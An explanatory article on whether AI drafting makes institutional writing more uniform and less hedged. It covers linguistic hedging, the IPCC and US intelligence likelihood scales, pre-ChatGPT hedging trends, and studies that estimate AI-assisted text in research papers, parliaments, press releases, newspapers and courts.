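# Whether AI drafting makes institutional writing more uniform and less hedged

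## Hedging, register and the claim about AI drafting

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes or edits prose on request. People who use one this way usually call it an assistant. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, researchers, peer reviewers, legislators' staff, press officers and clinicians have used assistants to draft much of their institutional writing, meaning text that someone writes in an official or professional role.

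A common worry is that AI drafting makes institutional writing more uniform, because many writers now pass their sentences through a few similar programs, and less hedged, because those programs remove the small words careful writers use to mark doubt. Some studies do find that assistants delete expressions of doubt, but others find that they add caution the evidence does not call for. Judging either claim takes some vocabulary, most of which linguists worked out long before LLMs.

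### One claim at four strengths

Suppose a hospital changes how it cleans its wards and infections fall. A report on the change could put the connection in any of these ways:

1. The fall in infections may be explained by the new cleaning routine.
2. The fall in infections is probably due to the new cleaning routine.
3. The fall in infections is largely due to the new cleaning routine.
4. The fall in infections is caused by the new cleaning routine.

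"May", "probably" and "largely" are hedges, words or phrases that limit the writer's commitment to a claim. George Lakoff brought the term into linguistics in 1972, for words that make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. Philosophers and linguists have since divided hedges into two types, and *Intuition-Talk*, an article on how philosophers appeal to intuition, gives their usual names, shields and approximators. A shield, such as "probably" in the second sentence, shows how sure the writer is of the claim. An approximator, such as "largely" in the third sentence, changes the claim's content. "Largely" leaves room for other causes without casting doubt on the routine's effect.

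A booster, by contrast, strengthens commitment, as "clearly" would if the hospital wrote "is clearly caused by". The fourth sentence sounds completely sure without one, because a plain statement in English is already strong. An editor can therefore make a sentence sound more certain just by deleting a hedge.

A text's expressed certainty is how sure it sounds, whether or not its claims are true. Hedges and boosters only partly determine it. Researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information, who compared scientific papers with news stories about them, treat certainty as a spectrum, lowered by words like "suggest" and "might" and raised by precise measurements. "Infections fell by 31.4%" sounds surer than "infections fell by about a third", even if both rest on the same count.

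Wording is calibrated when the certainty it expresses matches the strength of the evidence. If the hospital counted infections on one ward before and after the change, the first sentence is about right and the fourth is too certain. If it assigned forty wards at random to the old routine or the new one, and infections fell by half on the new one and stayed level on the old, the first sentence understates what the hospital knows. An editor who turns the first sentence into the fourth without new evidence introduces certainty inflation. An editor who adds "may" to a report of the forty-ward trial, when nothing in the material supports the doubt, introduces an ungrounded qualification.

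How much hedging is normal depends on the register, the variety of language suited to a setting. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), the linguist Ken Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in the same three disciplines and found hedges almost three times as common in the articles. A biology textbook states outright how cells turn the information in DNA into enzymes, while a biology article says it "seems likely that these genes may contribute" to a mechanism. Textbook writers present what the field has accepted, while researchers still have to win acceptance for something new. Earlier work that Hyland reviews found more hedging in editorials and review articles than in research papers, and less in popular science. A finding can therefore lose its hedges between journal and textbook without AI, just as press officers exaggerated findings before they had AI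 assistants. An assistant can also overstate a result by writing a journal abstract in the register of a textbook.

### What a hedge is for

Hyland had set out the basic account in *Writing without conviction?* (1996), a study of 26 molecular biology articles. Its main argument is that scientific hedging can't be understood apart from its social and institutional setting, because hedges help researchers get claims accepted by people who are free to reject them. In the 2005 overview, which also draws on interviews with academics, Hyland describes hedges as directed towards the claim, the writer and the reader.

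A hedge can make a claim more accurate. Scientists write "X may cause Y" when that is all the evidence supports, and "X causes Y" would misreport it. Oxford University Press' *The problem with overqualified research* (2020) gives an example from physics in which a lack of correlation "may be due to" an unevenness the researchers expected from one of their methods. The "may" leaves open other causes. Removing it would make the sentence neater but assert a cause the researchers had not established.

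Hedges also protect the writer. Academics gain reputation by making the strongest claim the evidence will bear, and lose it when a claim collapses. Writers manage this partly through grammar. They can write "it seems that", which names no one to blame, or "the model implies", which attributes the judgement to a model.

On Hyland's account, hedging involves the reader, because a flat assertion leaves the audience nothing to do. "We suggest" and "I believe" present a claim as a particular writer's position, one among several, and invite colleagues to weigh it. Confident people use these phrases too. In one of Hyland's examples, a philosopher writes "I believe" and then says that an opposing argument distorts a principle of justice.

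A single word often serves all of these functions at once, and Hyland warns that attributing a particular function to any given form "is hazardous". This is a problem for counting hedges, because the count combines words that record the limits of an experiment with words that are only polite.

### Informative, empty and evasive hedges

Some hedges carry information readers can act on. The CIA once asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to common expressions such as "likely" and "probably". For "likely", the analysts' most common answer was 70%, and 83% of them gave answers close to it. For "probably", the most common answer was 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officers. These words convey odds nearly as well as numbers do, so cutting one from a forecast removes information about how likely the event is.

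Other hedges add almost no information. The same survey asked about "next few years", which sounds like a limit on a prediction, but 19% of respondents took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. Stacked hedges are another example. In a physics passage that Hyland quotes, the authors suggest that two types of nucleation (the first step in forming a crystal or droplet) are taking place, and write that these "may possibly correspond" to nucleation on a surface. Removing "possibly" would not change what the reader learns.

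An evasive hedge hides a judgement the writer has already reached. For example, an inquiry might establish that a department lost its case files, then report that "record-keeping could perhaps be regarded as having been less than optimal". Each softening word protects somebody. This overlaps with the protective function that Hyland describes, and the difference is whether the writer knows more than they say.

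So a fall in the number of hedges does not in itself make writing worse. Deleting the "may" in the physics sentence removes information, deleting "possibly" from "may possibly" loses none, and cutting the inquiry's sentence down to "the department lost the files" serves the public. A lexicon count, which tallies words from a fixed list regardless of context, scores all three edits the same way.

### Two institutions that fix the words by rule

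Most writers choose hedges by what sounds right, but climate assessors and American intelligence analysts each use a written scale that assigns numerical probabilities to ordinary words.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven terms for likelihood, each with a probability range. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It contains the American scale, which also has seven steps, with two permitted sets of terms.

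| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
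| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |

The IPCC and ICD 203 use similar words for different ranges of probability. The IPCC ranges are nested, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "very likely" and "likely". In ICD 203, each range begins where the previous one ends, and "likely" stops at 80%. A climate author would call an event with a 40% chance and one with a 60% chance "about as likely as not", but an intelligence analyst would have to call the first "unlikely" and the second "likely".

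Both institutions distinguish how likely an event is from how well supported that judgement is. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and from these they judge confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues say these levels should not be read as probabilities. They also bar authors from using "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know", which is how people often use "fifty-fifty". ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

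Both bodies discourage excessive caution. The IPCC note allows authors to state a finding as fact where the evidence is overwhelming, and tells them not to make findings so general that they lose their substance. ICD 203 says analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". According to a National Intelligence University research brief, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, was among those that stated confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

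Writers do not always follow official rules for expressing uncertainty. In The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, and complains that its narrow bands require overly fine distinctions. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, recounts criticism that authors had applied the scheme inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. According to the IPCC's own note, readers may also interpret a likelihood word differently when the consequences are grave.

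Still, texts of this kind show most plainly how an assistant's stylistic edits can change a claim. In an IPCC chapter, changing "likely" to "very likely" for emphasis raises the lowest probability the sentence allows from 66% to 90%.

### Hedging before ChatGPT

Outside such institutions the norms are unwritten and differ considerably by field. Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 articles from eight disciplines, a total of about 330,000 words. The rate was 20.0 in marketing, 18.5 in philosophy, 18.0 in applied linguistics, 13.6 in biology, 13.3 in sociology, 9.6 in both mechanical engineering and physics, and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Hyland argues that physicists and engineers write for readers who share their background and methods, while marketing scholars and philosophers have fewer agreed grounds for a claim and have to persuade readers to accept it.

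Hedging also varies with type of text and first language. *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts* (Xie, Guo and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that abstracts use far fewer hedges and far more boosters than full articles. It compared 501 abstracts by native speakers of Chinese with 501 by native speakers of English, published between 2023 and 2025. The Chinese speakers used 9.67 hedges per 1,000 words and the English speakers 7.04. ChatGPT was already available, so AI assistants may have helped write abstracts in either set. But a journal's hedge rate would also change if it simply started publishing more abstracts, or more authors from one country.

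The two most useful studies of change over time count words and then check each hit by hand. Hyland and Jiang (2016), in *Change of attitude?*, searched about 2.2 million words for 140 expressions, using 360 articles published in leading journals in four fields in 1965, 1985 and 2015. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, did much the same with 240 articles from four other fields, published in 1960, 1990 and 2020. Checking by hand matters because the same word can be a hedge in one sentence and not in another. "Could" is a hedge in "the results could also be a result of", but not when it means that a model was able to do a calculation. The table gives each study's counts per 10,000 words at the first and last dates, and the final column divides hedges by boosters.

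| Field | Study | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 201.1 → 128.6 | 107.7 → 67.0 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| Sociology | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 187.8 → 148.7 | 88.8 → 57.3 | 2.1 → 2.6 |
| Electrical engineering | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 117.5 → 126.4 | 82.6 → 95.0 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Biology | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 130.2 → 148.4 | 76.3 → 51.7 | 1.7 → 2.9 |
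| Education | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 143.8 → 88.1 | 68.7 → 43.9 | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| History | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 132.6 → 84.3 | 89.7 → 58.6 | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Mechanical engineering | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 126.7 → 78.1 | 99.4 → 92.9 | 1.3 → 0.8 |
| Physics | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 117.9 → 70.6 | 89.9 → 84.0 | 1.3 → 0.8 |

Hedges fell in six of the eight fields, by more than a third in five of them, all before ChatGPT. This does not necessarily mean the writing became more certain. In applied linguistics, education and history, boosters fell about as fast as hedges, so authors were commenting less on their claims in either direction. In sociology, boosters fell faster than hedges. In physics and mechanical engineering, authors used fewer hedges but kept nearly all their boosters, and ended up with more boosters than hedges. Most of that shift came before 1990.

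These are small samples, 20 or 30 articles per field at each date, and the two word lists differ. Yang and Guo count "about" and "approximately" as hedges, and "most" and "largest" as boosters, though "largest" may state a measured fact, as when a paper describes its largest sample. Narrower studies, each of a single field, journal or topic, also find that hedges declined. *The Wax and Wane of the Authorial Stance in Applied Linguistics Articles* covers 416 articles from 2000 to 2020 and reports small but significant falls in both hedges and boosters. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) reports a decline in hedges over 25 years of research articles in the journal *Science*. *Epistemic stance and the construction of knowledge in science writing* reports that hedges fell and boosters rose in writing on a single research topic from 1972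 to 2017.

A much larger study supports the split between fields. In *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to find the sentences reporting results in about 755,000 abstracts from 14 fields, then compared boosters with hedges. Philosophy, classics and history leaned towards hedges, and every physical science leaned towards boosters. Over thirty years the balance in the humanities held steady, while the physical sciences and the fields that model epidemics, climate policy and water grew more assertive. In integrated assessment modelling, which combines climate and economic models, the ratio of boosters to hedges rose by 173% between 2010 and 2022.

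Puy and colleagues also asked whether the confidence was justified, which word counts alone cannot show. Of 2,942 papers on water models, only about a third mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords. The team read those papers in full and found that 30% of them had run a technical sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the results depend on uncertain inputs. The team concludes that roughly 90% of all the papers may have published numbers without a stringent check of this kind. Researchers could write with more certainty than their evidence supported well before LLMs were available.

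Any study of hedging since ChatGPT's release has to allow for these trends. In education, for example, hedges fell from 125.2 to 88.1 per 10,000 words between 1990 and 2020. If the decline continued at the same rate, the figure for 2024 would be about 83, and a researcher who attributed the drop since 2020 to AI assistants would be wrong.

### Five questions inside one claim

The claim that AI drafting flattens institutional prose bundles together five questions, and an answer to one of them does not answer the next.

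- **Do people use assistants?** Surveys and detection methods bear on this. A yes reveals little about the prose, because a writer may have asked only for help with spelling.
- **Do texts converge?** If every ministry takes up the same fashionable verb, the average text changes, yet the ministries may remain as different from one another as before. Homogenization means that the differences between writers shrink.
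- **Does certainty change?** Texts could grow more alike and more cautious together. Settling the matter means comparing wording with evidence, or a draft with its edited version.
- **Do people absorb the style?** The test is what they write and say with the assistant switched off.
- **Do norms follow?** Norms here are what editors, reviewers and supervisors come to expect. They could shift even if no individual writer absorbed anything, since people learn when to hedge partly from the texts around them, and assistants now help to write those.

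## How much institutional text is written with AI help

Writers rarely disclose that an AI assistant helped them. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) searched about 17,800 British and Swedish texts published since 2021 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", checked the hits by hand, and found no disclosures. Surveys can provide some of the missing information, but people may understate their AI use, and their answers do not show how much of a text the assistant changed.

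Most estimates come from analyzing the texts themselves. Researchers track words that assistants overuse, estimate the mix of human and AI writing that best fits the texts, train software to classify texts, or count a single telltale mark. These methods measure different things, so an estimate of 14% for press releases may not be comparable to one of 89% for research papers.

### Excess vocabulary

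During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated excess deaths by comparing the deaths in a year with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words:

1. For each year, count the share of texts that contain a given word at least once.
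2. Extend the trend from before ChatGPT to predict the share that would contain it now if nobody used an assistant.
3. Subtract the predicted share from the observed one.
4. Keep the words of style, such as "delves", and set aside words of subject matter, such as "coronavirus", which rise and fall with events.

A word that passes these steps is a marker word. Suppose it appears in a share *q* of unassisted texts and a share *a* of assisted ones. If assistants helped with a share *s* of all texts, then the share *p* of all texts containing the word is

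*p* = (1 − *s*)*q* + *sa*, so *s* = (*p* − *q*) / (*a* − *q*).

Researchers can observe *p* and predict *q*, but they cannot observe *a* because they do not know which texts had help. However, *a* cannot exceed 1, so *a* − *q* cannot either. Dividing *p* − *q* by a positive number no greater than 1 never makes it smaller, so *s* is at least *p* − *q*.

For example, if 22% of texts contain the word and the trend predicts 10%, assistants helped with at least 12% of all texts. If the word appears in 70% of assisted texts, the true share is 0.12 / (0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. The 12% floor is eight points below that. Six of those points are assisted texts without the word, and two are assisted texts that would have contained it anyway.

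Kobak and colleagues applied this method to 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as the trend predicted, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list gives a higher lower bound than counting a single word, because it catches more of the assisted texts. A list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave a lower bound of 13.4%, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. The team averaged the two and concluded that assistants had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. By the same measure, the four main COVID words had an excess of 6.9% in 2021.

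Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, converted the floor into an estimate of the true share. They divide *p* − *q* by 1 − *q*, which raises the floor in the example above from 12% to 13.3%. They then add marker words to the list until almost every assisted text should contain at least one, so that *a* is close to 1 and the floor is close to the true share. The list can't grow indefinitely, because eventually nearly every unassisted text also contains one of its words and the calculation becomes unstable. In simulations, the estimates were within two percentage points of the true share, whatever that share was.

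Those simulations gave the method the unassisted word frequencies, but for the real December 2025 estimate it has to project them three years past ChatGPT's release. If people have started to use AI-favoured words in their own writing, the method counts that writing as assisted. It also misses some AI use if people avoid "delve" so their writing doesn't look assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be small compared with direct AI editing.

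### Mixture estimates

To supply the missing *a*, a team led by Weixin Liang at Stanford University generates AI text and measures it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how its researchers did this for abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023 as a sample of human writing, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded how often each word occurred in the two versions. A mixture estimate then finds the blend of the two word profiles that best fits a new body of text. If 90% human and 10% AI fits best, the estimate is 10%. Liang's team first applied this method to peer reviews from AI conferences and, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), estimated that 16.9% of sentences at one 2023 conference were substantially modified.

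The estimate depends on how well the researchers' AI text matches what real users produce. In the earlier example, the marker word appeared in 70% of the AI text, which gave an estimated share of 20%. If a different prompt had produced the word in only 40% of the AI text, the same data would have given 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%. Holzwarth and colleagues point to a real case, in which two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 35% and 18%.

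The method also gives false positives. For text written before ChatGPT's release, Liang's team estimated AI use at about 1.5% in consumer complaints and 2–3% in corporate press releases. These rates are the baseline for interpreting any later figure.

### Classifiers and single markers

Suvanto and colleagues trained a classifier, which judges texts one at a time, on 1,400 human-written parliamentary texts in each language, all written before ChatGPT was released. They had one model summarise each text, then had models write a full text from the summary, because a politician might start from a few key points. The classifier gives every word and word pair a weight, which is positive if it is more common in the AI versions, and flags a passage as AI-written when the weights add up to more than zero.

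The detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written test paragraphs from the British set. If the errors were independent, a human-written text of ten paragraphs would have almost an even chance of containing at least one false flag. Suvanto and colleagues therefore ignored paragraphs under 30 words and any whose score was too close to call. This reduced false flags but missed some AI paragraphs.

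*A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, published by Georgetown Law, criticizes research that relies on commercial AI detectors. It cites a Stanford study in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English writers, and another in which detection fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after the AI text was paraphrased. Detectors are also less accurate on texts that mix human and AI passages, and most assisted institutional writing is probably mixed.

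The bias against non-native writers is hard to correct for because these writers also have more reason to use an assistant, so a high rate among them could reflect real use, false flags or both. Measuring excess vocabulary avoids this error, since it can compare each country's papers with that country's own earlier papers. But it can miss AI use by fluent writers, who may use assistants just as often but notice and delete the odd-sounding words. Kobak and colleagues give this as one possible reason for low estimates in English-speaking countries.

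Counting a single marker is the simplest method and the easiest to misread. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* (2025) reports how often members of both Houses of the British Parliament said "I rise to speak", a phrase one MP considers typical of ChatGPT. They said it 227 times in the first eight months of 2023, 131 times in the same months of 2024, and 601 times in 2025 up to late summer. A general election cut short the 2024 sittings and brought in hundreds of new MPs, which may account for some of both the fall and the rise. Requiring several markers at once makes false alarms rarer. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used such a rule, which flagged under 1% of abstracts from before 2023.

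### Research papers

The highest estimates are for biomedical research. Holzwarth and colleagues analysed 1.19 million open-access papers and found signs of AI help in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. The figure for full papers is higher partly because they are longer and help with any part counts. To compare sections fairly, the team took random 255-word passages from each. They found signs of AI help in 68% of passages from discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% of those from methods sections.

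For 2024, the same method gives 31% of abstracts, more than twice the 13.5% that Kobak and colleagues reported as a minimum. The two studies use different sets of papers, but Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the older method's built-in undercount. Their figures also fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing.

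The estimated rate of AI use in 2025 was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. Among the countries that publish the most papers, South Korea had the highest rate, at 85%, and the United Kingdom the lowest, at 28%. Some writers delete words that mark text as AI-written, which might explain part of the gap, but many researchers' use of AI assistants for translation would also explain part of it.

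A stricter test found a lower share of AI use in grant abstracts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied a classifier to summaries of projects funded by Japan's main public research grants, and classified 2,321 of the 12,101 for fiscal 2026 (19.2%) as AI-generated. The classifier might label an abstract that AI had only polished as human-written, while the biomedical study might count it as AI-assisted.

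### Press releases from companies and the United Nations

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 releases by the United Nations' country teams. They estimated that 13.7% of the text in the UN releases was AI-modified in the third quarter of 2024, up from 10.1% a year earlier and 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023. The 3.1% may reflect no AI use at all, because the method gives about the same figure for corporate releases from before ChatGPT. The share of releases containing at least some AI-modified text could be considerably higher than the share of text.

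The estimated share of AI-modified text in company press releases varies by distributor. On Newswire it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which tends to serve larger corporations, it reached 16.4% in December 2023 and stayed there. Small, young firms also had higher estimates in job advertisements, with 10–15% of the text AI-modified in some roles, compared with 3–4% across all advertisements on LinkedIn.

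Growth slowed sharply in all of these series after late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that the organisations willing to use assistants had already started, or that newer models' text is harder to distinguish from human prose with this method.

### Parliamentary texts

Suvanto and colleagues used a classifier to look for AI-generated paragraphs. It flagged at least one in 15.5% of the British texts they examined from the first four months of 2026, and in 9.4% of the Swedish texts from the 2025–2026 session.

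These figures describe different kinds of writing. Suvanto and colleagues say in their data section that the British corpus consists of written statements from Hansard, the official record of Parliament. But they call both sets "motions" when reporting results, as does the press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. The data section appears to be right. The British texts average more than 500 words, and one that the team reprints is a report on the government's objectives at an international whaling meeting. Ministers use written statements to inform Parliament of policy, and civil servants usually draft them, so the British figure is mainly evidence about government departments. Swedish motions are proposals by members of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, so the press release's headline fits Sweden much better.

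The classifier flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 1.0% of Swedish motions from the 2021–2022 session. The British rate rose to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. That increase is about nine statements, out of fewer than 800 a year, and could be chance. It still shows how much the measure can move without AI, but the rise to 15.5% is far larger.

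When the team classified each text as a whole, it flagged 6.5% of Swedish motions and 2.1% of British statements in the latest period. Some Swedish members may be generating whole motions, while British officials more often add an AI-written paragraph to a statement they wrote themselves.

### Em dashes in Congress

Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. AI assistants use this long dash freely, and standard keyboards have no key for it. Czuma counted only dashes with no space on either side, because the usual American press style puts spaces around them. The rate was 0.10 to 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024 and 0.217 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8% in 2025.

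Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance, including tests that the data had to pass. One test concerned datelines, the "WASHINGTON —" at the top of a release, which add an em dash that isn't a style choice. The plan allowed leftover datelines in at most 2% of releases, but about 5% had them, so the study failed the test and Czuma treats the result as exploratory. The leftover datelines probably did not create the trend, since most have spaces around the dash and were outside the main count, and they were most common in 2021, before the rise.

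The size of the effect is less certain. The plan required the rate after ChatGPT to be at least 1.5 times the earlier rate. Pooling all the releases gives a ratio of 1.55, but averaging the yearly rates gives 1.43, and the plan did not specify which method to use.

The timing of the rise also allows for other causes. Czuma used an interrupted time series to compare the trend before and after ChatGPT's release and found no jump at that date. Nearly all of the rise came in 2025, when a new Congress and a new administration took office. Staff turnover alone does not explain it, since the rate also nearly doubled in the 224 offices that issued releases every year, and it rose by similar amounts in both parties. Czuma suggests that assistants may have become good enough for routine office work only around then, but leaves open whether that or the change of Congress drove the rise.

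If the em dash counts as a marker word, the rise from 13% to 24.8% implies that assistants helped with at least 12% of releases in 2025. That holds only if offices would otherwise have kept using em dashes at the same rate, which the data cannot establish. Releases also became longer over the period, and a longer release is more likely to contain an em dash.

### Newspapers and courts

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector, which classed 9.1% as partly or fully AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. In the 2025 version of the study, the team read 200 flagged articles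 and found that seven disclosed AI use. The project's website, AI News Audit (2026), added articles up to June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but its update gives no new overall share.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) took a random sample of 200 US federal civil complaints for each year since 2019 and ran them through the same detector, which flagged 18% of those from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. Georgetown Law criticised the study, partly because the accuracy benchmark it cites for Pangram did not include legal writing. Shah and Levy's data partly address that objection, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. But people representing themselves are under-represented in the archive they used, so this result is weak evidence about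 how often the detector wrongly flags non-native speakers who file without a lawyer. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as filed by people representing themselves.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied only people who file without a lawyer, using a score based on three features of style. He found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of free-form complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, after subtracting the rate in older complaints. That is an average over almost three years, so the rate at the end of the period was probably higher.

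Some of these studies report figures for every year. The table puts each Swedish parliamentary session under the year in which it ended.

| Texts counted | Source | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts with signs of AI help | Holzwarth and colleagues | – | 9% | 31% | 53% | – |
| Full biomedical papers with signs of AI help | Holzwarth and colleagues | – | 19% | 52% | 77% | – |
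| UK written statements with a flagged paragraph | Suvanto and colleagues | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions with a flagged paragraph | Suvanto and colleagues | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| US federal civil complaints flagged | Shah and Levy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% |

All five series kept rising after September 2024, when the press release data end. This makes it less likely that the earlier plateau was a lasting limit for organisations, though none of the five covers press releases.

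### What prevalence leaves open

These estimates show that writers now use assistants for a large share of institutional text, but not how the assistants change it. The 89% counts a paper in which an assistant rewrote two sentences the same as one it drafted from notes.

Estimates of how much text is written with AI help also don't show whether writers have become more alike, since a whole field can start using a word associated with AI drafting while its authors otherwise differ as much as before. A small share of wholly generated texts could make a field more uniform than a large share of lightly corrected ones would.

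A rise in marker words also doesn't show whether writing has become more or less hedged. "Potential" is among the words with the largest excess, and "a potential cause" is a weaker claim than "a cause". But "crucial" is on the same list, and it usually makes a claim more emphatic.

The share of papers written with AI help can limit how much of a drop in hedging AI could explain. Suppose a field has Hyland's average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, and assistants helped with 19% of its papers, the biomedical figure for 2023. Even if they deleted every hedge in those papers, the average would fall only to 11.8, and any larger drop would need another cause. At the 2025 figure of 77%, the average could fall as low as 3.4, so AI alone could explain all but very large drops.

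## Whether papers and official texts have become more alike

People use "homogenization" for three different changes in a body of texts, and a study that finds one has not necessarily found the others.

### Three changes with one name

If five papers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hedges per 1,000 words, and assistants remove one hedge per 1,000 words from each, the rates become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each paper is less hedged, but the papers differ from one another in hedging as much as they did before.

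Now suppose that assistants move each paper's rate halfway towards 2. The rates become 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the gap between the highest and lowest halves to 2.

The average falls from 3 to 2 when all the papers shift together, but only to 2.5 when they become more alike. A study that tracked only averages would therefore report the larger change for the papers that had not become more alike.

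AI drafting can also make a paper reveal less about its author's background. Suppose native speakers of one language write papers with 1, 2 and 3 hedges, and native speakers of another write papers with 3, 4 and 5. If assistants add a hedge to each paper in the first group and remove one from each paper in the second, both groups end up with 2, 3 and 4. The number of hedges would then give no clue to an author's first language, although papers by speakers of the same language would differ as much as before.

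### Longer words and flatter sentences

The largest studies of scientific prose mostly measure the shared shift. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The preprints cover AI, statistics and quantitative biology from January 2015 and medicine from June 2019, all up to April 2026. For each field they averaged dozens of features month by month, then fitted an interrupted time series to each one:

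*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cI* + *dT* + error

Here *y* is the monthly average and *t* counts the months from the start. *I* is 0 before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1 from then on. *T* is 0 before that month and afterwards counts the months since. The trend before the release is *b* per month, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is the change in trend, so the new trend is *b* + *d*. The model therefore allows for trends that began before ChatGPT.

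The features are measured in different units, so the two researchers divide each yearly change in trend by the feature's standard deviation before ChatGPT, which measures how much it normally varied. The Flesch–Kincaid formula converts sentence length and syllables per word into a US school grade. In AI abstracts, its trend steepened by 0.54 grades a year, or 3.44 standard deviations. The table gives the same kind of figure for four other features. A minus sign means the trend turned downwards compared with its earlier course.

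| Feature of the abstract | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables per word | +4.15 | +3.78 | +2.75 | +1.24 |
| Reading ease (Flesch formula) | −3.50 | −3.41 | −2.56 | −0.87 |
| Depth of the deepest sentence | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |
| Variation in depth between sentences | −1.93 | −1.12 | −1.42 | −1.91 |

Sentence depth is the number of links in the longest chain of words in which each depends on the one before. In "infections fell on wards that changed their cleaning routine", the chain runs from "fell" through "on", "wards", "changed" and "routine" to "cleaning", a depth of five. The depth of the deepest sentence was level or rising before ChatGPT and has fallen since. Readability scores worsened mainly because words got longer, and sentence length contributed little.

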